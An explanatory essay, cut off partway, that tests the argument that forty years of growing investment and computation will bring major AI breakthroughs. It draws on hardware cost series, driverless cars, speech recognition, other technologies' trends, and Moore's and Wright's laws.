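# Forty-year horizons in technology forecasting: how much progress a few decades of investment and data collection can produce

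## The argument from a forty-year window

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, and when. Companies forecast a few years ahead to plan products, governments somewhat further to plan power stations and research budgets, and a smaller number of researchers and writers forecast decades ahead. In artificial intelligence (AI), many of the longest forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as people.

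People often forecast AI decades ahead by comparing it with computing. Forty years ago few people owned a computer and nobody had used the World Wide Web. AI now receives far more money, researchers and data than it did then, so another forty years ought to be enough for very large advances. Intel's chief technology officer made a forecast of this kind in August 2008, as the company celebrated its fortieth anniversary. techpartner.news reported his prediction that Intel would build machines more intelligent than people within its next forty years, or by 2048.

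### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Computing changed enormously over the last forty years.
2. The inputs to AI are larger now than they used to be, and they are still growing.
3. Progress follows inputs.

Therefore, major AI breakthroughs are likely within the next forty years.

Testing these steps takes a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
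|---|---|---|
| Forecast window | The stretch of time within which, according to a forecast, an event will or will not happen | Intel's 2008 prediction has a window that runs to 2048 |
| Median date | The date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened | Someone who thinks a commercial fusion plant is as likely as not by 2050 has a median date of 2050 |
| Hazard rate | The probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before | At a hazard rate of 2%, a bridge still standing on 1 January has a 1-in-50 chance of collapsing that year |
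| Doubling time | How long a steadily growing quantity takes to double | A budget that goes from $1 million to $2 million in 18 months, and to $4 million in the next 18, has a doubling time of 18 months |
| Order of magnitude | A factor of ten | From 1,000 to 1,000,000 is three orders of magnitude |
| Reference class | The set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the present one | For the future of AI, one person may pick computing and another nuclear fusion |
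| Input | What people put into a technology: money, computation, researchers' time or data | Hours of recorded driving that engineers use to train a car |
| Outcome | What the technology can do as a result | The share of trips the car completes without help |

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a claim about the past. In a classic statement of it, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in *Turing's Prophecy* that the same money buys a computer twice as fast every 18 months, and that it bought about 100 million times as much memory when he wrote as it had in 1948. Doubling every 18 months for forty years gives almost 27 doublings, or about eight orders of magnitude. Doubling every two years gives only twenty doublings, or six orders of magnitude, a hundredth of the growth.

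People may be drawing the wrong conclusion from this history. Kurzweil's figures measure how much computation a dollar buys, and computation is only an input to AI. If the range of tasks computers could do grew far more slowly than the speed of their chips, then computing did change enormously, but not in the quantity that matters for the forecast. The comparison also misleads if computing is not typical of its reference class. Using one of the fastest-changing technologies of the last forty years as the model for the next forty largely determines the forecast in advance.

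Premise 2 joins a fact about the present to a forecast. The forecast would be false if investors stopped paying, if chips or electricity ran short, or if developers ran out of useful data, and any of these could happen in year five as easily as in year thirty-five. Hardware gives some idea of the difficulty. At the 2008 event where Intel's technology chief made his prediction, the manager of its emerging materials group said that transistors would need new materials and designs to keep improving. Sixteen years later, the Computing Community Consortium (2024), which organises long-range thinking among American computing researchers, published the computer scientist William Gropp's view that gains in raw performance were stagnating and that further speed would have to come from greater efficiency as well as faster hardware.

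The argument depends mostly on premise 3. That premise would be false if each improvement required much more input than the one before, so that growing inputs produced shrinking gains, or if AI lacked some idea that money does not reliably produce. Gropp leans towards the second possibility. He thinks current systems imitate intelligence by processing vast amounts of data, without understanding as people do, and that genuine AI may come from combining machine learning with more human-like reasoning. If he is right, forty years of more chips and data could pass without AGI, or researchers could find the missing idea next year. A forecaster could learn little from the growth of inputs about which will happen.

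Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they establish only that AI will advance, not that it will advance far enough. People who make the argument seldom state the further premise it needs, that forty years of such progress would be enough to reach the breakthrough. How much progress is needed depends on which breakthrough a person has in mind. Eight more orders of magnitude of computation would be enough for a system that needs six, but not for one that needs twelve.

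### Three senses of "breakthrough"

People use the word "progress" for a research result, for a product that works reliably, and for AGI. A research result has to succeed only once. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof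 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the result is still complete.

A product has to work nearly every time, for strangers, in conditions its makers did not choose. AGI has to do this across almost all cognitive tasks, including ones its makers did not have in mind.

Self-driving cars show that turning a research result into a product can take most of a forty-year window. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, the first year of a window ending in 2026. Around 2014, an early car from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. When he gave the interview in October 2025, driverless cars were making thousands of real trips, but he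 still described the work as not even near done. Rare situations caused much of the delay. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster, observed in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue published by Habryka, that vision systems had seemed good enough for cars, except in unusual or hostile conditions, five to ten years before the cars began to be viable.

At the end of the forty-year window, people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. When Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said the Riemann proof marked the arrival of superintelligence, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that "level-5" driving, in which a car needs no human in any conditions, still does not exist. LeCun added that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while the companies have billions of hours of training data. Other users objected that self-driving cars already take paying customers and that a 17-year-old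 has had seventeen years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

Both objections have some force, but the taxis are a product, while LeCun was asking for the general ability to learn a new skill quickly. A system that matches people at virtually any cognitive task would need that ability. By his standard, forty years was ample time for the demonstration, barely enough for the product and too little for AGI. His remark also counts against a simple version of premise 3, because the input he names is plentiful and the outcome still lags.

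Research results do not always come early. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. Four successive forty-year windows have passed without a proof, and the hypothesis remains unproven in the fifth.

Some of what people are waiting for comes after AGI. Those who worry about jobs, for example, want to know when AI will actually do the work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives only a 50% chance that this gap will be shorter than ten years, which is a quarter of the forty-year window.

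### When some people think AGI is already here

A forecast of AGI means little without a definition, and by late 2026 the lack of an agreed definition had become a practical problem. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, test or standard of evidence.

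Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software specific to OpenAI and 62.7% with the neutral software that all developers can use. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system must work out without instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, according to the benchmark's organisers, even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

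Others date AGI's arrival differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived with the language models of the time, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), thinks today's systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less text. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had thought it might be five to ten years off.

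Suppose someone had predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive within forty years. In Agüera y Arcas's view, that prediction had come true by 2023. Hassabis expects it to come true a year or two before the 2030 deadline, and Bach would want to see a different kind of machine first. All three are looking at largely the same systems. Much of their disagreement is about what "AGI" means, and no amount of data about inputs will resolve that part.

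### Why forty years

The forty-year figure comes from human affairs rather than from anything in AI research. Forty years is roughly a working life, so a 25-year-old choosing a career and a government that has promised her a pension both have good reason to ask what will happen in that time. It is also the planned life of much expensive equipment. The United States first licenses a nuclear reactor for forty years, and investors in one have to guess the demand for its electricity in the final decade of that license. Looking back also influences the choice, since older people remember the world of forty years ago well even though it already looks remote, and Intel was celebrating an anniversary of this length. In 1950, Alan Turing chose a fifty-year horizon instead.

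Research planning is a weaker reason for using a forty-year window than one might expect, because researchers will picture the world in forty years if asked, but draw up plans for only about a third of that time. In his 2024 remarks, Gropp said he thought the computers of 2067 would blend specialised and general-purpose parts, but he warned that predicting technology is tricky because major innovations, such as social media, often come as a surprise. The same organisation looked much less far ahead when it set out to guide research. The Computing Community Consortium's *Visions 2025 Initiative* (2014) asked where computing was going over the next 10 to 15 years, and planned workshops on the opportunities, disruptive trends and blind spots of that period.

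### "Could happen within" and "will probably take"

"AGI could happen within forty years" is a very weak claim, because it means only that the probability is not negligible. Someone who puts that probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% can both agree with it, and neither has to admit a mistake if 2066 comes without AGI.

"AGI will probably take forty years" is a much stronger claim. It implies that AGI is unlikely in the 2030s, that it will probably arrive around 2066, and that we understand the remaining work well enough to consider both an early and a very late arrival improbable. An engineer who has dug tunnels can sometimes make this kind of estimate for a new one, but nobody has comparable experience building AGI.

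The conclusion of the argument from computing lies between these two. It puts the probability of a breakthrough by the end of the window above 50% but does not specify when in the window it will come. Intel's technology chief said that the machines would come, not just that they could, so Intel's forecast will have failed if they do not exist in 2048.

Listeners easily confuse these claims, as one published forecast shows. In Cold Takes' *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, put the probability of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by the end of the century. Elsewhere on Cold Takes, he explains that he means AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. His median date was thus about forty years away. Ege Erdil, another participant in the 2023 dialogue, also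 gave a median about forty years away, but for the automation of nearly all remote jobs.

Karnofsky gives more than one chance in ten that transformative AI comes before 2036, at most about two in five that it comes between 2036 and 2060, and about one in three that it comes after this century or never. He does not claim that it will take forty years, and someone who reads him that way and makes no preparations for the years before 2036 is disregarding the first of these possibilities.

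## What forty years changed in computing

### The arithmetic of doublings

A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(40/*d*) in forty years. That factor is about 100 million for a doubling time of eighteen months, about a million for two years, and about 10,000 for three years. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a small error in it produces a large error in the result. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of two years and the true figure is 2.2, the predicted growth factor will be about a million and the actual one about 300,000.

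Real forecasters face much larger errors, because the rate itself has changed from decade to decade. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates the cost of calculation from the pencil arithmetic of 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends these estimates to 2022. It gives prices for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now train most AI. The table shows what some of the measured rates would produce if each lasted forty years.

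| Period and hardware | Time for a dollar to buy twice the computation | Growth if the rate lasted forty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985, computers | 3.2 years | About 5,700 times |
| 1985–1995, computers | 11 months | About 8 trillion times |
| 2005–2015, CPUs | 3.4 years | About 3,900 times |
| 2015–2022, CPUs | 21 years | About 4 times |
| 2015–2022, GPUs | 3.7 years | About 1,800 times |

Forecasts extrapolated in 1995 and 2022 could each have relied on a careful measurement of real hardware, yet they would have differed by a factor of a trillion or more. Estimates of progress within a single decade can also differ. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* cites an earlier version of Nordhaus's work for a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, which compounds to a factor of ten billion over forty years rather than trillions.

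### Four ways to measure the hardware

Electronic computing spans two forty-year periods, 1945 to 1985 and 1985 to 2025. How much it grew in each depends on the measure used.

The simplest measure of progress is the speed of the fastest machine. ENIAC, completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second. The Cray-2 of 1985 peaked at about 1.9 billion operations a second, roughly 400,000 times as many. At the end of the second window, El Capitan, in California, led TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) supercomputer ranking with 1.809 exaflops (billion billion arithmetic operations a second), about 950 million times the Cray-2's speed. A Chinese machine, LineShine, overtook it in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list with 2.198 exaflops. LineShine was still first in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

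Very little of this came from faster clock speeds. The Cray-2 had four main processors running at about 244 million cycles a second. LineShine's run at 1.55 billion, only about six times as fast, but it has almost 13.8 million of them, and each does more per cycle. A machine like this is useful mainly for jobs that programmers can split into millions of pieces. It also needs a buyer willing to supply 42 megawatts of electricity, so the speed of the fastest computer partly reflects how much governments will spend.

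A computer's measured speed also depends on the test. TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, which has them solve a huge set of equations of a kind that suits them well. On HPCG, a test closer to many scientific simulations, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops), or 1% of its Linpack score.

TOP500 no longer includes the largest collections of chips either, because AI companies are buying them. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. According to these figures, the two largest AI sites together have the computing power of about 2.1 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs. One H100 can do about a million billion low-precision operations a second, so the two sites can do about a thousand times as many operations a second as LineShine, though LineShine's arithmetic is much more exact.

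Nordhaus's series tracks the price of calculation instead of its speed. He takes the cost of owning and running a machine, adjusts it for inflation, and divides it by the amount of calculation the machine can do. His fitted rates imply that a dollar bought about two million times as much calculation in 1985 as in 1945. The next 21 years added another factor of 1.4 million, so calculation per dollar grew about twice as fast as it had before 1985. With Coyle and Hampton's rates from 2000 onward, the total gain from 1985 to 2022 is a factor of about 3 million for someone who kept buying CPUs, and nearly 30 million for someone who switched to GPUs in 2006. These totals are rough because Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton priced chips.

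Nordhaus had to keep changing the task he used to measure computing speed. His early figures rest mostly on addition, while his later ones use SPEC, a suite of demanding programs that includes chess and particle physics. To check that his index had not drifted, a colleague had a Dell personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person with a pencil in this direct test and 410 billion times as fast according to the index, which is very close for a comparison across a century and a half.

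Counting raw arithmetic gives a much steeper fall in price. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* puts the cost of a billion operations a second at $46.4 million in 1984, $956 in 2000 and three cents in late 2017, with the first two figures in 2018 dollars. Up to 2000 this roughly agrees with Nordhaus. From 2000 to 2017 it shows a roughly 30,000-fold fall, while Coyle and Hampton's CPU rates imply a fall of about 80-fold. Much of the gap probably comes from counting operations rather than timing whole programs, since a program that spends half its time fetching data gains little from a chip that multiplies faster.

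A third measure is the number of transistors per chip, which Moore's law says doubles about every two years. There is no figure for 1945, because engineers did not build the first chips until the late 1950s. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its 80386 of 1985 had 275,000. NVIDIA's B200, a leading AI chip in 2025, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is about 750,000 times as many as the 80386 had, or a doubling about every two years.

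Computer performance does not always grow at the same rate as the number of transistors on a chip. Nordhaus found that performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU performance grew more slowly than Moore's law throughout the period they studied, which began in the late 1990s. Heat is part of the reason for the slower growth. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and fit more of them into the same area without using more power. After that, chips began to overheat, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers added more processors to each chip instead.

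For AI, the most relevant series is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It reflects hardware prices, budgets and the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s took just under a million operations to train, and that NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, took tens of billions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, hundreds of trillions of times as many as NETtalk.

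Most of that growth came after 2010. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months afterwards. At those rates, it doubled 15 times in the 25 years to 2010 and 26 times in the next 13.

| Series | What it counts | Growth in the first window | Growth in the second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest computer | Operations per second on one machine | About 400,000 times | About 950 million times |
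| Cost of calculation | Calculation per inflation-adjusted dollar | About 2 million times | 3 to 30 million times (to 2022) |
| Transistors per chip | Components on the chip | About 120 times (from 1971) | About 750,000 times |
| Training compute | Operations used to train one AI model | Very roughly 100,000 times (late 1950s to 1987) | Hundreds of trillions of times (1987 to 2023) |

The four rows for the second window describe the same industry but differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. The millionfold growth people usually have in mind is close to the growth in transistors. The computation that went into leading AI systems grew far more, because developers spent more on each system while hardware also got cheaper.

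### Driverless vehicles

In 1987 a five-tonne Mercedes van drove itself about 20 kilometres along a Bavarian autobahn that had not yet opened to traffic, reaching 96 kilometres an hour. Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University Munich had fitted it with cameras and a cabinet of microprocessors. In 1995 their Mercedes saloon travelled in traffic from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It drove about 95% of the distance itself, and a person had to take over every 9 kilometres on average. The longest stretch without help was 158 kilometres.

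Progress over the next decade was hard to see. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant travelled just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years after the drive on the empty autobahn.

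Waymo then grew quickly, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides in 2025 and just over 20 million in its history, so about three-quarters of its rides to that point came in the last year of the 1985–2025 window. Its cars had driven 171 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, according to Oh, and more than 270 million by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the pace at 50 million miles a quarter.

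The cars also seem to be safer than human drivers where they operate. Waymo calculates that over those 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. That works out to about one such crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. Waymo made the comparison itself, and it covers five metropolitan areas that the company chose to serve.

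Driverless cars still have trouble on motorways, where Dickmanns began. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, without hurting anyone. The next day another tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways*). The 1987 drive took place on an empty autobahn, so it gave no indication of how long it would take to deal with construction workers on the road.

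The driverless taxi business is also still developing. California's regulator recorded more than 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, the company's busiest month in the state, but Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### Speech recognition

In the mid-1980s IBM built Tangora, a "voice-activated typewriter" with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Users had to train it on their own voices and pause after every word. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, at Carnegie Mellon University, recognized continuous speech without training on the speaker's voice, but its vocabulary was only about 1,000 words. It recognized 96% of words correctly when a strict grammar limited which words could come next, and 71% without the grammar.

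Ordinary conversation was much harder for computers to transcribe, because people mumble, interrupt and start again. IBM's systems got about 43% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations in 1995, about 15% in 2004 and 5.5% in 2017. Microsoft reported 5.1% that year, close to the error rates of the professional transcribers both companies had tested.

From 1995 to 2017, IBM's error rate fell by a factor of about eight, or three halvings. Over the same years, the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew roughly 2,000 to 7,000 times, or 11 to 13 doublings. Each halving of the error rate therefore came with about four doublings in computation per dollar. The total computation used probably grew by more than that, since researchers were also spending more dollars. The last error rates need some care, because by then trained people disagreed with one another about what the speakers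 had said.

A 1990s benchmark for office computing shows how speed, an input, can be mistaken for an outcome. SYSmark98, one of the benchmarks Nordhaus examined, timed personal computers on common programs, including the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. A faster machine scored better even if the program made the same transcription errors.

### Computation, methods and data

These gains cannot be clearly divided between computation and other causes, because the contributions are mostly not additive. Dickmanns's computers could not process a whole video image fast enough to steer by it. His team therefore used a mathematical model of the van's movement to predict where the edges of the lane would appear next, and had the computers examine only those small patches. This method made up for the missing computation, but the van could not detect hazards outside the patches.

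Speech recognition offers a more controlled comparison. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced part of a standard recogniser with a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable connections. They trained both versions on the same 309 hours of telephone conversations. The error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, without any extra data.

Most of the fall came from the new method and newer hardware together. Researchers had tried neural networks on speech since the late 1980s, but had mostly given up on them in favour of statistical models that took less computation to train. Training a network with so many layers became practical only when GPUs were available, so the new method would have been unusable on 1988's hardware. The old method would have gained little from the hardware of 2011.

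Data became more important later. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio, about 2,200 times as much as Seide's team used. OpenAI could not have processed that much audio without the additional computation.

For driving, nobody has published a comparison as clean as Seide's. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Ajeya Cotra said that vision systems had to get "a fair amount bigger" and that the cars also needed a lot more tinkering. Waymo's engineers added laser sensors and detailed maps, and the company had to test city by city. Cheaper chips sped up some of this work, but the company still had to wait for rare events to occur on real roads.

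### Whether the outcome followed the input

The claim that progress follows inputs is not literally true. By the end of the second window, a dollar bought millions of times more computation, while the cars had become about five times safer than human drivers and speech recognisers made about an eighth as many errors. This comparison is a little unfair, because an error rate cannot fall below zero and it is hard to say what a driver a million times better than a person would do differently. Some technologies also go from useless to useful over a narrow range of performance. A car can work all day as a taxi if it hardly ever needs help, but not at all if it needs help every 9 kilometres.

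Steady growth in computing power did not bring steady progress in AI. The cost of calculation fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, when driverless cars were a research project and even the best recognisers still could not handle telephone speech. Speech recognition errors fell sharply, and driverless taxis arrived, after the price of CPU computation had begun to fall more slowly. A forecaster who knew only the hardware prices would have expected the decade of major AI progress about twenty years too early.

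There is a similar mismatch in the wider economy, where productivity growth in many countries has slowed since the mid-2000s even though digital technology seemed to be advancing quickly. Coyle and Hampton studied this puzzle and found that computation had kept getting cheaper, with the price decline slowing mainly after about 2015. They conclude that computing power is not holding productivity back, and that firms need skills, investment and new ways of organising work to benefit much from it. They note that only a minority of firms have managed this so far.

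Cotra's reply explains the timing better. In the 2023 dialogue she argues that AI capabilities start to get good once developers have very large amounts of computation. She says almost everyone who came close to predicting when AI would become interesting had reasoned this way. Her main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who tied his forecasts to the computing power of the brain. She said he was "looking super good right now". She thinks it would have been reasonable beforehand to give even odds that AI would stay dull however much computation people had, because some deep insight was missing. But she thinks the record should then have moved people strongly towards her view.

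If she is right, we should expect a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise. A system that needs 10^20 operations of training will do nothing impressive at 10^12 or 10^16, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the extra computation was being wasted. The training figures fit this quite well. The computation used to train AI models grew fastest after 2010, and so did the models' abilities, so the input to watch was training computation rather than the price of a CPU.

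The argument should be discounted somewhat because it picks out the forecasters who did well, and plenty of people could have reasoned from computation and still been wrong about the amount required. It also fits language models better than cars. Cotra herself said in the dialogue that products built on language models had disappointed her. She said 2023 had brought roughly what she had pictured for 2021, and she attributed the delay to the difficulty of making things work in practice. In the same discussion, Ege Erdil gave only a 50% chance that in thirty years he would conclude that a leading computation-based model had captured most of what mattered.

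The evidence of the last forty years still favours Cotra over anyone who says that computation did not matter, because the methods that finally worked needed a great deal of it. However, her argument does not establish how much computation the next advance will need. In 2009, an engineer who knew the exact price of a chip and the trend in training compute would still have had no good way to tell whether useful speech recognition needed ten times more computation or ten million times more.

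## Whether technological trends last for decades

Someone could have made the forty-year argument about aircraft in 1969. On 12 September 1929 a British seaplane set an air speed record of 358 miles an hour. By 1969 the record was 2,070, and governments were spending far more on aviation than they had in 1929. Another forty years at the same rate would have taken it to about 12,000 miles an hour. In 2009 it was 2,193, a speed that an American SR-71 spy plane had reached in 1976, and nobody has beaten it since. (Rocket planes have flown faster, but they do not count towards this record.)

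Growth in how far people travelled from Earth stopped even more abruptly. In 1929 nobody had been to space. Yuri Gagarin went about 200 miles up in 1961, and nine years later the crew of Apollo 13 were 248,655 miles from Earth. *Artemis II astronauts break Apollo distance record on historic flyby of the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that this record stood for more than half a century, until the Artemis II crew flew round the Moon in April 2026. SAN's *Artemis II reaches record-setting distance from Earth in moon mission* gives their farthest point as 252,760 miles, less than 2% beyond the old record.

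Both records are narrow measures. Flying became much cheaper and safer after 1969 without becoming faster, and how far people travel from Earth depends on government funding as well as on engineering. But anyone who argues from the price of computation also relies on a single data series.

Other technologies have done much better. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that solar modules (the panels without their installation) have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. According to Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price of lithium-ion battery packs was $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of about 16% a year. DNA sequencing improved faster than computing for a while. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used thirteen years of data, starting in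 2001, on the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, and its estimate amounts to a fall of 57% a year.

| Technology | Measured quantity | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Official air speed record | 1929–1969 | Up 4.5% |
| Aviation | Official air speed record | 1969–2009 | Up 0.1% |
| Crewed spaceflight | Farthest anyone has been from Earth | 1961–1970 | Up about 120% |
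| Crewed spaceflight | Farthest anyone has been from Earth | 1970–2009 | None |
| Solar modules | Cost per watt | Since 1990 | Down 12% |
| Batteries | Price of a pack per kilowatt-hour | 2010–2025 | Down 16% |
| DNA sequencing | Cost per human-sized genome | 2001–2013 | Down 57% |

For comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year.

Some of these rates cannot last. Sequencing a genome cost about $5,000 in 2013, and forty more years at the measured rate would bring the cost to about a hundred-billionth of a dollar. Prices can also fall for reasons other than better technology. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's 8% drop partly to a cheaper battery chemistry, but also to excess factory capacity and intense competition.

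### Choosing a technology because it went well

People compare AI with computing partly because computing improved so much, and this biases the comparison. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. Only five became cheaper by more than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The median technology's cost fell by about 6% a year. At that rate, a technology becomes about eleven times cheaper in forty years.

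Thirteen of the 66 technologies showed no statistically reliable improvement. Coal costs about what it did in 1890 after adjusting for inflation, and electricity from nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive over the period Farmer and Lafond plotted. Their list probably understates how many technologies fail to improve, because they used whatever records were available and few people keep price records for products that failed to sell.

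Other collections show a similar spread. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces Benson and Magee's estimates that 28 fields of technology improved at rates from 3% to 65% a year.

It is also hard to predict which technologies will do best. In 1980 wind power cost less than a tenth as much to build as solar power, so a forecaster had good reason to choose wind as the most promising renewable technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind is now slightly more expensive than solar on average.

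In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) report that many technologies improve exponentially, including beer production and offshore gas pipelines, but most do so far more slowly than computers. They therefore half agree with Bill Gates, whom they quote as saying that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", because exponential improvement is rare.

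Forecasters who use hardware prices to estimate how much computation AI developers will be able to buy have a good reply to the charge of selection. They chose the comparison because AI runs on computers, not because hardware trends were successful. This reply does not justify expecting AI's abilities to grow as fast as its hardware, since speech recognition and driverless cars improved far more slowly.

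### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters mostly use two rules to extend a cost trend. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend only on time:

cost = B × e^(−at)

where B is the cost at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *a* is the rate of improvement. Wright's law makes it depend on how many units people have ever produced. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936:

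cost = B × x^(−w)

where *x* is cumulative production, B is now the cost of the first unit, and *w* measures how quickly makers learn. Every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage.

If Moore's law describes the true cause of progress, technology improves over time regardless of spending. Under Wright's law, progress comes from effort, as in premise 3 of the forty-year argument, and slows when production stops growing quickly.

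Historical data seldom distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's law also implies that cost falls exponentially over time, at a rate *a* = *wg*, where *w* is the law's exponent. When Nagy and colleagues wrote, for example, production of solar modules was doubling about every three years and their cost was falling by about 10% a year. This fits both Moore's law and a version of Wright's law in which each doubling cuts the cost by about 26%.

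Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting a technology's cost on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula only to data from before a chosen past year, forecast the cost in every later year and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula based on annual production alone, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. They dropped a formula combining time with cumulative production because it fitted past data well but its forecasts had large, erratic errors.

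Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Forecast errors grew faster as the horizon lengthened. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

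Moore's and Wright's laws will give different forecasts once production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at their current rates, so their growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's, and they consider it an open question which law is better. They cite a study of the Second World War, when military demand rather than falling prices drove production up. The study found that the extra production lowered prices, but that the two laws predicted about equally well.

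### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to miss. Their model starts with *y*, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year,

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. The shocks follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the yearly volatility.

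Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a bad year, the next year starts from wherever the shock left the cost, so shocks accumulate. A forecaster using an ordinary trend line instead expects the cost to return to the line.

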